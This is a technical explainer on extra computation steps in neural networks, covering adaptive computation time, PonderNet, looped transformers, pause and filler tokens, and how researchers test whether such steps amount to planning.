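# Extra computation steps in neural networks: adaptive computation time, recurrent depth and pause tokens

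## What are extra computation steps, and what would make them planning?

Extra computation steps are operations that a neural network performs beyond its usual minimum, after receiving an input and before giving an output, while no new information arrives from outside. Researchers add them by running the same part of the network repeatedly, placing meaningless symbols before the answer begins, or making a game-playing program wait a few moments before its first move. Accuracy often rises, sometimes by a lot. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) gave small networks a way to learn how many steps to take on each input. By 2026, researchers were testing related ideas on language models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

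The reason for the gain is less clear. A chess player who pauses before moving is usually working out what would happen next, and a network that does better after a pause might be doing the same. It might also be finishing a long calculation, using the added steps as scratch space, or responding to an incidental detail of how researchers added them.

### Layers, tokens and a fixed budget

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights set during training, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function. The results, called activations, go on to the next layer. A forward pass is one run through all the layers, from input to output. Graves takes the number of layer-to-layer transformations as the obvious measure of computation time. Layers cannot run in parallel, because each uses the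 output of the one before. The network's serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each depends on the result of the previous one.

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a state forward. Graves writes it as

$$s_t = \mathcal{S}(s_{t-1}, W_x x_t), \qquad y_t = W_y s_t + b_y,$$

where $x_t$ is the item at time $t$, $s_t$ the state and $y_t$ the output. The weights $W_x$, $W_y$ and $b_y$ come from training, and the function $\mathcal{S}$ stays the same at every time step. The state holds everything the network retains of what came earlier. A longer sequence therefore brings more serial computation, whether or not the added items contain anything.

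Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer adjusts the vectors at all positions at once. Within a layer, attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones, never the reverse, and a multilayer perceptron then works on each position separately. Both add their results to the vector instead of replacing it. The running total at a position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original token vector and the output of all previous layers. After the last layer, an unembedding step converts this total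 into scores for every token in the vocabulary, which are used to choose the next token. To write another token, the model runs again with the new one appended.

The number of layers does not depend on the question. GPT-3 applies all 96 of its layers whether it is predicting the word after "the capital of France is" or the first digit of the answer to a long multiplication. Attention does somewhat more work on longer texts, but length is a poor guide to difficulty. *Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers* (2026) describes this as wasteful, because a common word in a predictable context needs far less processing than a rare word in an unfamiliar construction.

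Transformers can, to some extent, vary how they use their fixed number of layers. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) tested pretrained models on stories about family relationships and found that some reached a plausible answer in fewer layers when the story was easier. These models still ran all their layers on the easier stories and could not add more for harder ones.

### Three places to add steps

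The most direct way to add computation steps is to send activations through the same layers again. A looped transformer applies one block of layers several times, and the number of passes is its recurrent depth. The same weights can therefore be run at many depths. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) describes an ordinary transformer, by contrast, as bound to a single level of computation.

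A small example is parity, the task of deciding whether a sequence of digits contains an odd or even number of ones. The task needs only one rule, "switch whenever the next digit is a one". Starting from even, four passes over 1, 0, 1, 1 give odd, odd, even, odd. Each pass needs the previous result, so the added computation is serial. Graves points out that the task is much harder for a shallow network that receives all the digits at once, because the number of distinct patterns grows exponentially with the number of digits.

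A transformer can also do extra computation at positions added to the text. Ten dots between a question and its answer give the model ten more positions, and every layer runs at each of them. Some developers train a model with a special pause token for this purpose. Filler tokens are ordinary dots or counting placed before the answer of a model without that training. Suppose the question is how many legs three spiders and two ants have in total. The model might compute 24 at one dot and 12 at another, in parallel in the same layers, and attention at the final position could then collect both numbers for adding.

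Adding dots does not let the model perform more steps in sequence, though. The tenth layer at any position uses only what the first nine layers have produced at that position and earlier ones, so even with a thousand dots the serial depth is still the number of layers. Chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning, escapes this limit because each written word goes back in at the first layer and carries a result with it. A few methods also compute hidden positions one after another, as in *Thinking into the Future* (2026), whereas pause tokens go through in parallel. Parallel positions can still help a great deal. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), the best filler roughly doubled the accuracy of two large language models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on systems of equations.

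Finally, an agent, meaning a program that acts in an environment, can be given extra time steps. The standard test is Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push may make a level unsolvable. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines a thinking step as a time step in which the agent receives the same observation again and the environment ignores its action. The paper's network solves more levels after a few such steps. It has three recurrent layers that each run three times per time step, so six thinking steps at the start of a level add 6 × 3 × 3 = 54 layer applications before the first real move. These run in series, because each step starts from the state at the end of the previous one.

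### What would count as planning

Solving more levels after a pause is a fact about behaviour, and several kinds of machinery could produce it. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that earlier work had inferred planning from this sort of behaviour without making precise what the word meant. In their terms a plan is simply a sequence of future actions, $\{a_t : t > t_0\}$. A network *causally represents* a plan when it meets two conditions:

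- Prediction. Some simple model $m$, such as logistic regression, can read the plan from the network's present state $z_t$. For a later situation $s_k$, the action that the network eventually takes is $a_k \approx m(z_t, s_k)$.
- Causality. When a researcher modifies $z_t$ so that $m$ gives a different action, the network's later behaviour changes to match.

Suppose $m$ decodes from the agent's activations that a certain box will go right, and a researcher edits the activations until $m$ outputs "up" instead. If the agent then pushes the box up, the represented plan helps determine what the agent does. If the box still goes right, $m$ may have decoded a by-product that doesn't affect the agent's actions.

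Taufeeque and colleagues define search more narrowly, as a process that generates several possible plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value. The plans may be partial and the evaluation rough, but the network must compare more than one plan, so repeatedly revising a single plan does not count as search.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for planning: the agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let the plans influence its actions. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward, usually also require an explicit world model, a component that predicts how the environment will respond to an action. The game-playing system MuZero has one and runs a tree search over it. Bush and colleagues drop that requirement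 because the agents they study have no such component, and they accept any method of predicting consequences. They argue that their definition is close to those used in other fields. Classical AI treats planning as the search for a series of actions that reaches a goal, and neuroscientists have defined it as selecting actions by how desirable their outcomes are.

The two sets of definitions overlap but are not the same. A plan can be causally represented without any evaluation, and evaluation is the hardest of Bush and colleagues' conditions to test, because the evidence for it consists of signs such as an agent dropping a route that turns out to be blocked. The choice of words affects how researchers describe closely related Sokoban networks. Bush and colleagues describe something resembling a parallel search in two directions, while Taufeeque and colleagues conclude, with low confidence,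 that no explicit search takes place.

Lookahead is a weaker notion that is enough for many purposes. It is computation that represents later actions or states, even just one later move, and uses them to choose the present output. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) contrasts lookahead with heuristics based on the current position. A chess network may play a knight fork, an attack on two pieces at once, because forks are often good and have a recognisable shape on the board, without representing the capture that follows. A network that does represent the capture can choose the same move.

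For a language model, the future action is a later word. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) tests for planning by checking whether an internal feature encodes the later word and whether suppressing that feature changes the words leading up to it. Suppose a line of verse has to rhyme with "light" and ends "through the long cold night". The model planned if it wrote "long cold" because it already represented "night", but not if it found the rhyme only after writing "cold".

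### Reading and editing activations

These definitions refer to what goes on inside a network, so testing them takes methods that read activations or change them.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some quantity, such as the direction a box will move next, from a network's activations (Alain and Bengio, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, 2016). A high score shows that the activations contain the information, but Taufeeque and colleagues stress that this is not enough to show that the network uses it.

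The logit lens applies the final unembedding step to the residual stream after each intermediate layer, which ranks the words the model would output if it stopped there. Lincroft and colleagues caution that this is an approximation, because later layers may overwrite a word that ranks high at layer 10 and may rely on information that never appears as a top word.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes activation patching as overwriting some activations during one run with stored activations from a run on a different input, then measuring the effect on the output. Lincroft and colleagues give the example of copying a state from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer shifts from "Rome" to "Paris", the copied state was sufficient to cause the shift.

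Jenner and colleagues take an activation from the network's run on a slightly altered chessboard and patch it into the run on the original board. Because they patch in this direction, a large change in the network's output means that the replaced activation held information necessary for the original answer.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) treats evidence of both what information the activations contain and what the model uses as necessary for a rigorous study of planning. Probes also need a control, because a probe may work out the agent's next moves by itself. Bush and colleagues therefore trained a second set of probes on the raw Sokoban board. Only the margin by which the probes on the network's activations beat this baseline is evidence about the network.

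A model can also contain information about later words without having prepared for them. Wu and colleagues, in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024), use "pre-caching" for computing something now because later positions will need it, and "breadcrumbs" for features that serve the current word and happen to be useful later as well. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, describe another cause, circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that training rewards at one position can also appear at positions where it doesn't help, and a probe would find it in both places.

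### Four explanations for a gain

Extra computation steps would count as planning if the network used them for lookahead. It would have to represent later moves, words or states during those steps, and those representations would have to change what it does now.

Iterative refinement can improve an answer without representing anything that happens later. For example, Newton's method for the square root of 2, started at 1, gives 1.5, then about 1.4167, then about 1.4142, each a better approximation of the same number. Computing parity by repeated switching also doesn't require representing later events, though its intermediate values are partial results rather than approximations.

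Extra positions may simply give the model more room to store and compute things. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes pause and filler tokens this way, as meaningless symbols that nevertheless expand the computation in a forward pass. The spiders' legs and the ants' legs, for example, would each get their own position. This added capacity would help with any task that has separate parts to store or compute.

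Extra steps may affect performance only through side effects. Added tokens shift the position at which the answer begins, change the input to attention, and may act as a cue by resembling some format in the training data. An agent's recurrent state may need a few time steps to settle at the start of a level, regardless of what it computes afterwards. Experiments with filler give some support to this explanation. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the language model Qwen3-235B did slightly better at four-digit multiplication with Fibonacci numbers as filler, but its accuracy fell to nearly zero when the filler was the names of animals or colours. If only the number of added positions mattered, the choice of filler should have made no difference.

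| Explanation | Harder problems | Contents of the activations | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookahead | Gain grows with the number of moves to foresee | Later actions or states, beyond what a probe gets from the raw input | Editing a later action changes the present output to match |
| Iterative refinement | Gain grows with the number of dependent steps | Partial results, or better and better versions of the present answer | Editing a partial result changes the answer; there is no later action to edit |
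| Parallel room | Gain grows with the number of independent parts, and stops where the chain outruns the layers | Intermediate values at the added positions | States from an unrelated problem, patched into the added positions, remove the gain |
| Side effect | No steady relation to difficulty | Nothing specific to the problem at the added steps | The gain survives that same patch; a different cue or shift can reproduce it |

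Difficulty is the easiest of these to vary and probably the least informative. A longer puzzle tends to need more foresight, more dependent steps and more storage, so a gain that grows with length fits three of the four rows. Matching steps to difficulty also doesn't prove that a network has learned the right procedure. In *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* (2026), networks learned to use more computation on more complex tokens without being instructed to, but this did not guarantee that they generalised the underlying algorithm.

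Activity during extra steps can also mislead by looking like deliberation. Inferring deliberation from such activity is disputed for rats that pause at a junction in a maze. During the pause, the activity of place cells, neurons that each fire at a particular location, sweeps ahead into the left and right arms in alternation. *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* (Pezzulo, Cartoni and colleagues, 2016) links the pause to deliberation because of these sweeps. But *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences* (Nakano, Barry and Clopath, 2026) reports the same alternation at corners where the animal could go only one way.

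Interventions are the best way to distinguish between the explanations, but a failed edit is hard to interpret because the researcher may have changed one copy of the information and left another in place. More than one explanation can also be true at once. A looped network might refine a plan, in which case refinement and lookahead would describe the same computation. Ten dots might give a language model room for an intermediate sum and also cue it to answer in a certain format. If a researcher replaced the model's states at the dots with states from an unrelated problem and half the gain remained, that half could not depend on anything the model had computed there about the question.

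## How does a network learn when to stop computing, and what does its stopping time track?

A network that runs longer on some inputs than on others needs a rule for stopping. Graves introduced adaptive computation time (ACT), in which the network learns when to stop as it learns the task. Networks with ACT or one of its successors often run longer on harder inputs. Whether this amounts to deliberation depends partly on what the training rewards.

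### Adaptive computation time

With ACT, a recurrent network can update its state several times on one item before moving to the next. Let $s_1, s_2, \ldots$ be the states after successive updates on a single item, and $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ the outputs the network computes from them. Every update uses the same weights. A flag on the input marks the first update, so the network can distinguish a new item from another pass over the old one.

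After each update, a small added component called the halting unit computes

$$h_n = \sigma(W_h s_n + b_h).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $W_h$ and $b_h$ come from training. The value $h_n$ is the halting probability at step $n$. The network keeps a running total of these values and stops at the first step where the total reaches $1-\varepsilon$:

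$$N = \min\{\,n : h_1 + \cdots + h_n \ge 1-\varepsilon\,\}.$$

Graves sets the halting threshold to $1 - \varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$. A sigmoid never quite reaches 1, so with a threshold of exactly 1 every item would need at least two steps.

The network's answer is a weighted average over all the steps. Each step before the last has its own halting probability as its weight. The last step gets the remainder, $R = 1 - (h_1 + \cdots + h_{N-1})$, so that the weights $p_1, \ldots, p_N$ add up to 1:

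$$y = \sum_{n=1}^{N} p_n y_n, \qquad s = \sum_{n=1}^{N} p_n s_n.$$

Suppose the halting unit gives 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. The running total is 0.3, then 0.8, then 1.2, which passes 0.99, so $N = 3$. The remainder is $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$, and the weights are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. If the outputs at the three steps are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, the answer is $0.12 + 0.35 + 0.18 = 0.65$. The last output, which has had the most computation, gets only a fifth of the weight.

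Averaging states makes sense only if a point between two states has a meaning between theirs. Graves gives several reasons to expect this, including that training tends to move all the weight onto a single step, which leaves nothing to average. But in *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time*, Figurnov, Sobolev and Vetrov (2017) took image networks trained with a version of ACT, made them stop at the first step whose halting probability exceeded 0.5, and used only that step's output. Accuracy fell by at least 5%, so the weight in these networks had not settled on one step.

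### The price of a step

A network that only had to minimise its errors would use as many steps as it could. Graves therefore adds a ponder cost for each item, $\rho = N + R$, and trains the network to minimise

$$\hat{L} = L + \tau \sum_t \rho_t,$$

where $L$ is the prediction error, the sum runs over the items in the sequence, and $\tau$ sets the price of computation relative to error. In the example the cost is $3 + 0.2 = 3.2$.

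The cost includes the remainder $R$ because gradient descent cannot directly reduce the number of steps, $N$. Gradient descent trains a network through many small adjustments to its weights, each in the direction that reduces the total. $N$ is a whole number, and a small adjustment usually leaves it unchanged, so it gives no direction to follow. $R$ does change with small adjustments. For example, raising $h_1$ by 0.01 lowers $R$ by 0.01. Training therefore treats $N$ as fixed and reduces $R$. This raises the early halting probabilities, and eventually their running sum reaches the threshold one step sooner.

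The cost jumps at that moment. For example, the second and third halting probabilities might stay at 0.5 and 0.4 while the first rises from 0.3. When the first is just below 0.49, the total after two steps is still under 0.99, so $N$ is 3, the remainder is about 0.01 and the cost is about 3.01. At 0.49 the network stops after two steps, the remainder becomes $1 - 0.49 = 0.51$, and the cost drops to 2.51. Graves at first described the cost as smooth and corrected this after colleagues pointed out the jumps. Training ignores the jumps, apparently without much harm, though Figurnov, Sobolev and Vetrov object that they rule out a standard technique for training networks with random components.

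The slope of the training objective shows what the halting unit learns from. For every step before the last,

$$\frac{\partial \hat{L}}{\partial h_n} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\,(y_n - y_N) + \frac{\partial L}{\partial s}\,(s_n - s_N) - \tau.$$

The first two terms estimate how much the error would grow if some weight moved from the last step to step $n$. If that growth is larger than $\tau$, training lowers $h_n$ and the network tends to run longer. If it is smaller, training raises $h_n$ and the network tends to stop sooner. The formula does not include difficulty, so a hard input on which further steps achieve nothing should get a short run, just as an easy one does. The term with $s$ matters too because the state carries over to later items, so a step can be worth taking if it improves a later prediction.

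Graves also tried a seemingly more natural penalty, which treated $h_n$ as the probability of stopping at step $n$ if the network reached it, and penalized the expected number of steps. The networks learned to keep this penalty low while still running many steps, by setting the first halting probability just below the threshold and the next ones to zero. With a first value of 0.98 and a stop at step 10, the expected number of steps is about $0.98 \times 1 + 0.02 \times 10 = 1.18$, although the network runs all ten. The tenth output has a weight of only 0.02, but it still dominates the average if it is a hundred times larger than the first.

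### PonderNet

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, return to that more natural reading of the halting unit and close the loophole by averaging something else. In PonderNet the halting probability $\lambda_n$ is the chance of stopping at step $n$, given that the network has not stopped before. The overall chance of stopping at exactly step $n$ is then

$$p_n = \lambda_n \prod_{j=1}^{n-1} (1-\lambda_j).$$

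The same three halting probabilities now lead to a different result:

| Step | Halting probability | Weight in ACT | Chance that PonderNet stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.14 |
| Later | – | 0 | 0.21 |

In this example, ACT always stops at the third step, whereas PonderNet continues to a fourth about one time in five. If three steps are the limit, PonderNet can add the remaining probability of 0.21 to the probability of stopping at the third step, which raises it to 0.35.

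The training objective is

$$L = \sum_{n=1}^{N} p_n\, \mathcal{L}(y, \hat{y}_n) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\|\, p_G(\lambda_p)\big),$$

where $y$ is now the correct answer, $\hat{y}_n$ the network's prediction at step $n$, and $\mathcal{L}$ the error of that prediction. ACT averages the outputs and then measures the error of the average. PonderNet measures the error at each step and averages the errors. If the correct answer is 1 and two equally weighted steps output 0 and 2, ACT counts this as a perfect answer and PonderNet as two bad ones. Every step at which the network might stop therefore has to give a usable answer by itself. The loophole closes because an inflated output at step 10 would simply be a wrong answer at step 10.

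The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of the network's stopping times is from a geometric distribution. In a geometric distribution, the chance of stopping is the same $\lambda_p$ at every step, and the average number of steps is $1/\lambda_p$. Setting $\lambda_p$ to 0.2 therefore expresses a preference for about five steps. The equivalent setting in ACT, $\tau$, does not translate so directly into a number of steps. The divergence term also keeps some probability on every number of steps, so the network continues to run for both fewer and more steps during training, and it discourages stopping far too early or far too late. The experiments set its weight, $\beta$, to 0.01.

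At test time, PonderNet stops with probability $\lambda_n$ after each step $n$, and it outputs only the prediction from the step where it stops. Figurnov, Sobolev and Vetrov had already combined the product formula with a geometric prior in 2017. Their image networks only matched ACT's balance of speed and accuracy, so the more principled mathematics doesn't guarantee a better network.

### What the extra steps achieve

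Graves tested ACT on four artificial tasks. In one of them, parity, the network receives 64 numbers at once, some of them zeros. Without ACT it was wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With $\tau$ at 0.03 or below, the average error was under 5%. In the more successful networks, the number of steps grew roughly in proportion to the number of nonzero inputs.

In the logic task, each input contains truth values and a list of up to ten logic gates to apply in order, and the network must carry the result over to the next input. The network got about 20% of sequences wrong without ACT and almost none with the time penalty $\tau$ at 0.01 or below. In the addition task, it keeps a running sum of numbers with up to five digits. Networks with ACT solved this task at every value of $\tau$ Graves tried, and those that used the fewest steps took about one extra step per digit,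 as a person does when adding on paper.

In the sorting task, the network receives up to 15 numbers one at a time and then has to put them in order. ACT cut the error from around 12% to around 6% but used roughly nine times the computation. The steps were concentrated near the end of the list, presumably because most of the comparisons happened there.

Graves acknowledges that the parity, logic and addition tasks suit the method unusually well. Each packs a sequential problem into a single input, and one update gives too little serial depth to solve it, so almost any way of adding depth ought to help. The number of steps also tracked difficulty less closely than the parity and addition results suggest. Some networks took more than ten steps to evaluate a single logic gate, the easiest case in that task. At low values of $\tau$, networks that solved parity equally well differed widely in how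 long they took. Stopping time therefore depends on the procedure a particular network learned as well as on the problem.

Banino and colleagues repeated the parity task and found that PonderNet, which averaged about three steps per input, was more accurate than ACT. In a harder version, they trained both networks on strings with up to 48 relevant digits and tested them on strings with 49 to 96. PonderNet remained almost perfectly accurate, averaging about five steps, while ACT did no better than guessing. Three to five steps are too few to process dozens of digits one by one, so each step must combine many digits in parallel.

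PonderNet was also less sensitive to its settings than ACT. It failed on parity only when $\lambda_p$ was 0.9, which corresponds to about one step, and when the prior favoured ten steps it still used only about three. ACT solved the task at only a few values of $\tau$ in these experiments, and did worse than in Graves's own.

On bAbI, a set of twenty kinds of question about short stories, PonderNet had an average error of 0.15, against 0.29 for the Universal Transformer, an early looped transformer with ACT. Both solved all twenty tasks, and the gap between their errors is much smaller than the variation between runs (0.9 and 1.4 respectively). PonderNet's saving in computation is more impressive. Banino and colleagues report 1,658 steps for PonderNet and 10,161 for the Universal Transformer.

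Their last task, paired associative inference, is the most informative about what the steps do. The network's memory holds pairs of images, such as A with B and B with C. When asked which image goes with A, it has to choose C over a C from another chain. PonderNet was right 97.86% of the time and the Universal Transformer 85.60%. When the two images had appeared together as a pair, both networks scored between 97% and 99%, so PonderNet's advantage was limited to questions that required chaining two pairs. MEMO, a network designed for this task, did about as well, with 98.26%. Getting from A to C through B takes two steps, the second of which depends on the first. Serial depth makes this kind of calculation possible, and it involves no future action or state.

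### Where the pauses fall in ordinary text

Graves also trained networks to predict Wikipedia text one character at a time. ACT made little difference to accuracy, and the networks used few extra steps. They consistently added them at the spaces between words, and added more at commas and full stops than at spaces. They also added steps at the opening brackets of the formatting tags in the raw text.

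Two details count against the explanation that the network runs longer whenever it is uncertain about the next character. Its uncertainty and error were high throughout the random identification numbers in the text, but it took no extra steps there. The slope of the objective would lead one to expect this, because no amount of computation helps to predict a random digit. The network also took longer at full stops, even though the next character is nearly always a space and so is easy to predict.

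Graves suggests that the network uses the extra steps at these boundaries to predict the next word, clause or sentence, and notes that human readers also slow down there. Training could reward this, since a better state helps predict later characters as well as the next one. This would be a case of what Wu and colleagues call pre-caching, and it would come close to lookahead if the state represented a particular upcoming word. But the pauses alone can't show that the network is preparing for upcoming text, because it might equally be updating its summary of the clause that just ended. That would also improve later predictions and happen at commas and full stops. Graves measured where the extra steps occurred but did not check whether the states represented upcoming words.

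### Does running longer mean deliberating?

Deliberation usually means weighing possible courses of action, and an image classifier has none to weigh. If its stopping time follows the same pattern as another network's, that pattern is not good evidence that the other network is deliberating.

In *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026) trained a recurrent image classifier that runs for up to five steps. It makes a prediction at every step, and a small added network determines how much each prediction counts. A penalty discourages reliance on later steps. The more of an image the researchers covered, the more the classifier relied on later steps, although it had never seen partly covered images in training. It also spent longest on ambiguous or unusual images.

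The classifier's times correlated modestly with human reaction times across images (0.299, or 0.258 after controlling for each image's difficulty), although it had never trained on human data. The match was far from complete. People recognise horses quickly, for instance, and the classifier was slow on them. The network always runs all five steps, so "time" here means how much the final answer depends on the later ones. Still, a penalty on time was enough to make a classifier with nothing to plan take longer on difficult images, much as people do.

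Figurnov, Collins and colleagues (2016), in *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks*, let an image network stop at different times in different parts of a picture. The network spent more steps on objects than on background, and maps of the steps predicted where people look. The maps scored up to 84.7% on a standard measure, but only after the researchers blended them with a simple blob in the centre of the picture, and such a blob scored 83.4% by itself. The maps do resemble human attention, but they predict it only slightly better than assuming that people look at the middle of photographs.

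Stopping time can also have only a weak link to difficulty on problems that require reasoning. *SLPO* (2026) trains language models that reason in hidden vectors instead of written words. A gate learns when to stop the reasoning, based on whether the resulting answers are correct. The paper measures a problem's difficulty by how often the model fails it in 32 attempts. The model tended to compute for longer on harder problems, but the correlation was 0.30 on one set of problems and 0.26 on another, so difficulty accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in stopping time.

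In one method, the mathematics specifies exactly what has to happen before the network stops. Eyzaguirre and Soto (2020), in *Differentiable Adaptive Computation Time for Visual Reasoning*, built a network that answers questions about pictures of coloured shapes. At each step it updates a running answer, and a quantity $p_n$, which can only shrink, limits how much any later step can change that answer. With $d$ steps left, the network stops once

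$$c\,(1-p_n)^d \ge r + p_n d,$$

where $c$ is the probability of the leading answer and $r$ that of the runner-up. The left side is the lowest that the leader could fall and the right side the highest that the runner-up could rise. Suppose $c = 0.8$, $r = 0.1$ and three steps remain. If $p_n$ is 0.1, the leader keeps at least 0.58 and the runner-up reaches at most 0.4, so the network stops. If $p_n$ is 0.2, the bounds are 0.41 and 0.7, and it continues.

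So this network stops when the remaining steps can no longer change its leading answer. The number of steps correlated strongly with the form of the question, which in this dataset ranges from naming the shape of the red object to following a chain of several spatial relations. A question that needs more dependent steps will generally take longer to settle, whether or not the network considers alternatives. When Eyzaguirre and Soto used ACT in the same network, it neither improved the results nor varied the number of steps in a meaningful way. The questions were the same, so the difference came from how the network learned to stop.

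A network can take extra time without a halting unit. Taufeeque and colleagues study Sokoban agents that have no such unit but sometimes walk in circles before pushing a box.

### Stopping at the right time or just repeating?

ACT both repeats the network's update and varies the number of repetitions. In *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Fojo, Campos and Giró-i-Nieto (2018) separated these changes with a control network that repeats its update the same number of times on every input. It has no halting unit and keeps the last state instead of an average. They trained it on Graves's parity and addition tasks and counted a task as solved at 98% accuracy.

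| Task | Method | Average repetitions | Training steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | ACT, fastest setting | 1.81 | 53,000 |
| Parity | Fixed at 2 | 2.00 | 22,000 |
| Addition | ACT, fastest setting | 5.08 | 899,000 |
| Addition | Fixed at 3 | 3.00 | 997,000 |
| Addition | Fixed at 5 | 5.00 | 514,000 |

Fixed repetition solved both parity and addition, and learned them faster than ACT. Fojo and colleagues also say it needed fewer repetitions, which is true for addition but not quite for parity, where ACT averaged slightly under two. The fixed number still has to suit the task, since two repetitions were enough for parity but too few for addition. ACT needs tuning as well. With $\tau$ at 0.001, it averaged almost twelve repetitions on addition and did not solve it.

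Two passes on every input are enough to solve the parity task at every length, so the network needs repetition but does not need to match the number of passes to the difficulty. This undercuts the most natural reading of Graves's experiment, where networks used more steps for more digits and so seemed to adjust their effort to what the task required. Fojo and colleagues leave open why repetition helps, and neither of the explanations they suggest involves looking ahead. Repetition may encourage the network to refine an estimate gradually, or the extra nonlinear operations may let the same weights represent more complex functions.

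Figurnov, Collins and colleagues went beyond these two toy tasks and ran a similar control on ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs. They measured how many layers an image network with ACT used on average, then built an ordinary network that used that many layers for every picture. At the image size used in training, the ordinary network was more accurate in three of four comparisons, for example 75.69% against 75.05%. A version of ACT that varies its steps across the picture did better than the ordinary network on images larger than those used in training, with 78.39% against 77.57% in one comparison. Varying the computation can therefore improve accuracy, but here it did so when the network could skip parts of a large picture.

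Looped transformers have renewed interest in how networks learn when to stop, because several of them use a halting gate like PonderNet's. In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) investigate why such gates often perform poorly. They point out that the gate decides when to stop at test time, but its probabilities also determine how much the error at each loop counts during training, as in PonderNet's objective above. If the gate rarely stops at the second loop on a certain kind of problem, the network gets little training in answering such problems at that loop. A poor result could therefore come from stopping at the wrong loop or from states that don't produce good answers.

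To separate these, they trained some networks with no gate. They gave the error at each loop a fixed weight that was the same for every input, such as 0.3 for the first loop, 0.21 for the second and so on. After training, they added a rule that stopped the network when the top answer's score exceeded the runner-up's by a set margin. The task was to evaluate arithmetic expressions modulo 23 with up to ten operations, and the networks could loop up to six times.

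The networks with fixed weights reached 99% accuracy with an average of about 1.5 loops. Networks with a learned gate, which used the same geometric weighting as a prior, needed 2.8 loops to reach 95%, or 3.6 with a more complex gate, and none reached 98%. The learned gates still ran more loops on expressions with more operations, but the networks did not learn to solve these harder problems well. One such network was only 76.1% accurate even when it ran all six loops on every expression, so better timing could not have fixed this.

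In a further experiment, Popescu and colleagues traced the fault to the states by freezing the trained networks and fitting new gates, which could affect only the stopping. The new gates worked well on a network trained with fixed weights, but on a network trained together with a gate, they did no better than the original one. A gate can evidently learn when to stop, but training it together with the network had left it with poor answers to choose from.

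Uncertainty in the networks with fixed weights also tracked difficulty, even though these networks had never learned a stopping policy. At a given loop, uncertainty rose with the number of operations in the expression (rank correlations of 0.98 to 1.00). Harder expressions took more loops to resolve, and the margin rule detected this. The same pattern held for expressions longer than any in training.

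The advantage over learned gates was smaller elsewhere. On parity, nearly every method reached about 99% accuracy, and the fixed-weight networks needed 1.2 to 1.3 loops while the learned gates needed 1.4 to 2.4. Popescu and colleagues then tested simple stopping rules on Ouro, a family of looped language models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and a gate that its developers had already trained. Across twelve combinations of model and benchmark, the best simple rule was more accurate than the gate in five and used fewer loops in seven, but did both in only three. Many of these differences are tiny. Because the researchers could not retrain Ouro with fixed weights, this experiment tests the stopping rule but provides little evidence about the damage that joint training might do.

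*RecurTrace* (2026) reports a learned gate that beat the best fixed number of loops by 2.2 percentage points on MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems, at the same total computation. The result held in every training run, and the gate mostly added loops to questions that benefited from them. This is the clearest evidence that choosing when to stop can improve accuracy over repetition alone. However, the gate needed a minimum of two loops and could collapse without it. Requiring the second loop on every question raised the number of correct answers from 1,199 to 1,313, and the learned gate then added another 53.

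## What can extra steps compute in principle?

Fojo and colleagues needed only two passes per input to solve parity. Adding a thousand dots after a question, by contrast, does not increase a transformer's serial depth. Complexity theory, which studies how much time, memory or hardware a problem requires, makes this difference precise. Researchers use it to work out which problems a network could solve with the best possible weights, whether or not training would find them.

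### Positions add width, passes add depth

Let $h_i^{\ell}$ be the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. In a transformer that reads from left to right,

$$h_i^{\ell} = F_\ell\big(h_1^{\ell-1}, \ldots, h_i^{\ell-1}\big).$$

Each layer takes its input only from the layer below, so extra positions increase only the width, which is the amount of computation done in parallel. Extra passes through a block of layers increase the depth. If a model has $s$ opening layers, a block of $b$ layers that runs $r$ times and $t$ closing layers, its total depth is $s + rb + t$. For example, with two opening layers, a block of four and two closing layers, one pass gives a depth of 8 layers and ten passes give 44.

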